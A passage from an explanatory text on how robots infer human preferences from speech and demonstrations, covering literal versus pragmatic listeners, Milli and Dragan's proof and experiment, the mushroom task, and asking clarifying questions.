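Here ε is the probability that the speaker is unreliable, and an unreliable speaker picks one of the three remarks at random. With ε = 0.1, even a robot that assumes β = 5 for sincere speakers puts the probability that the owner minds the rug at only 0.93, instead of 0.999. If an unreliable speaker repeats her first remark, hearing it three times doesn't raise that figure, so repetition doesn't make the robot overconfident. The model doesn't identify liars, though, and a speaker who deliberately misleads the robot would do more harm than one who talks at random.

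### Whether to take people literally

A robot could avoid some of these errors by reading less into what people say. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) argues for this in the case of robots that learn from demonstrations. A "literal" person does what is best for her, while a "pedagogic" person tries to teach the robot. The paper also calls a robot literal or pedagogic, depending on which kind of person it assumes.

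Suppose somebody walks along a pavement beside some grass. If walking on the grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to walk on either, while a pedagogic person walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. Starting from even odds, a literal robot that sees her on the pavement concludes that there is a two-thirds chance the grass is off limits. A pedagogic robot is certain that it is, so it is badly wrong if she was only going for a walk.

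Milli and Dragan proved that a literal robot with a pedagogic person always does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a literal person. The proof has three steps:

1. A literal robot is the best possible partner for a literal person, so a pedagogic robot can't do better with her.
2. A person who teaches does at least as well with a literal robot as one who doesn't.
3. Together, these put the literal robot with a teacher at or above the pedagogic robot with a non-teacher.

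The proof covers any task in which the person and the robot share the same aim, so it also applies to speech. There, a literal listener replaces the literal robot, and a pragmatic listener replaces the pedagogic robot.

They also tested the robots on demonstrations from 60 people on grid maps with three colours of tile, each either safe or costly. Some participants only collected points, while others, the teachers, knew a learner would watch them. As expected, the literal robot inferred the rewards more accurately than the pedagogic robot from the non-teachers' demonstrations. It also did slightly, but not significantly, better with the teachers, even though the pedagogic robot's model had been fitted to demonstrations like theirs.

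One reason was that only 70% of the people asked to teach behaved more like the pedagogic model than the literal one. When the researchers simulated this mix of people, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. This explains only part of the result. The pedagogic robot's inferences didn't improve when the researchers gave it a mixture of both models, even though the mixture predicted people's behaviour much better.

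Milli and Dragan proved that a speaker model can make better predictions but lead to worse inferences. Suppose most remarks are clear and a few are ambiguous. A model can score well by predicting exactly how often people make the clear remarks, which the robot would understand anyway. A model that is worse at this but better at predicting who makes the ambiguous ones would be more useful. The point also applies to language models, whose basic training rewards them for predicting text.

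The proof is weaker support for literal listening than it first appears. It compares the two mismatches, but a designer needs to compare what a pragmatic robot gains with people who teach and what it loses with people who don't. Suppose the four combinations score as follows:

| | Person teaches | Person doesn't teach |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic robot | 10 | 4 |
| Literal robot | 6 | 5 |

These invented scores are consistent with the proof, since 6 is more than 4. But the pragmatic robot gains 4 with a teacher and loses only 1 with a non-teacher, so it is the better choice if more than 20% of people teach.

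"Literal" also has a narrower meaning for words than for demonstrations. Milli and Dragan's literal robot still compares a demonstration with others the person could have given, but a literal listener ignores what else the speaker could have said. A robot that listens this way may never move when told to keep out of the water, because staying still satisfies the instruction.

The mushroom task tested this with remarks that people chose from menus. The pragmatic listener gained far more on each instruction than it lost on each description, so it beats the literal listener if at least 14% of the remarks are instructions. Inferring the horizon, which amounts to keeping several speaker models, helped here, although a mixture of models hadn't helped Milli and Dragan's robot. However, Sumers and colleagues had tried values of β from 1 to 10 and used the one that worked best on these remarks, an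 advantage that a robot with a new owner would not have.

Given this evidence, a robot should probably interpret different kinds of remarks differently. If the listener in the mushroom task had interpreted instructions pragmatically and descriptions literally, its average gain over the literal listener would have been 0.18 instead of 0.15. That rule was chosen after seeing the results, so it needs to be tested on new speakers.

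When the literal and pragmatic readings lead to different actions, the robot can ask. After "avoid the rug", a literal robot would stay put and a pragmatic one would go round, so the robot could ask, "Should I go round it or wait here?" If the owner answers by Boltzmann choice with β = 1, "wait" raises the probability that she wants the robot to stay from 0.17 to 0.57, and "go round" lowers it to 0.01. An owner who didn't know the robot could wait also learns this from the question. Ghosal and colleagues found that comparisons can be more informative than demonstrations when people make many mistakes, because a comparison can leave out options that would reveal little. A question like this has the same advantage over waiting for another remark, provided the owner wants one of the two options.
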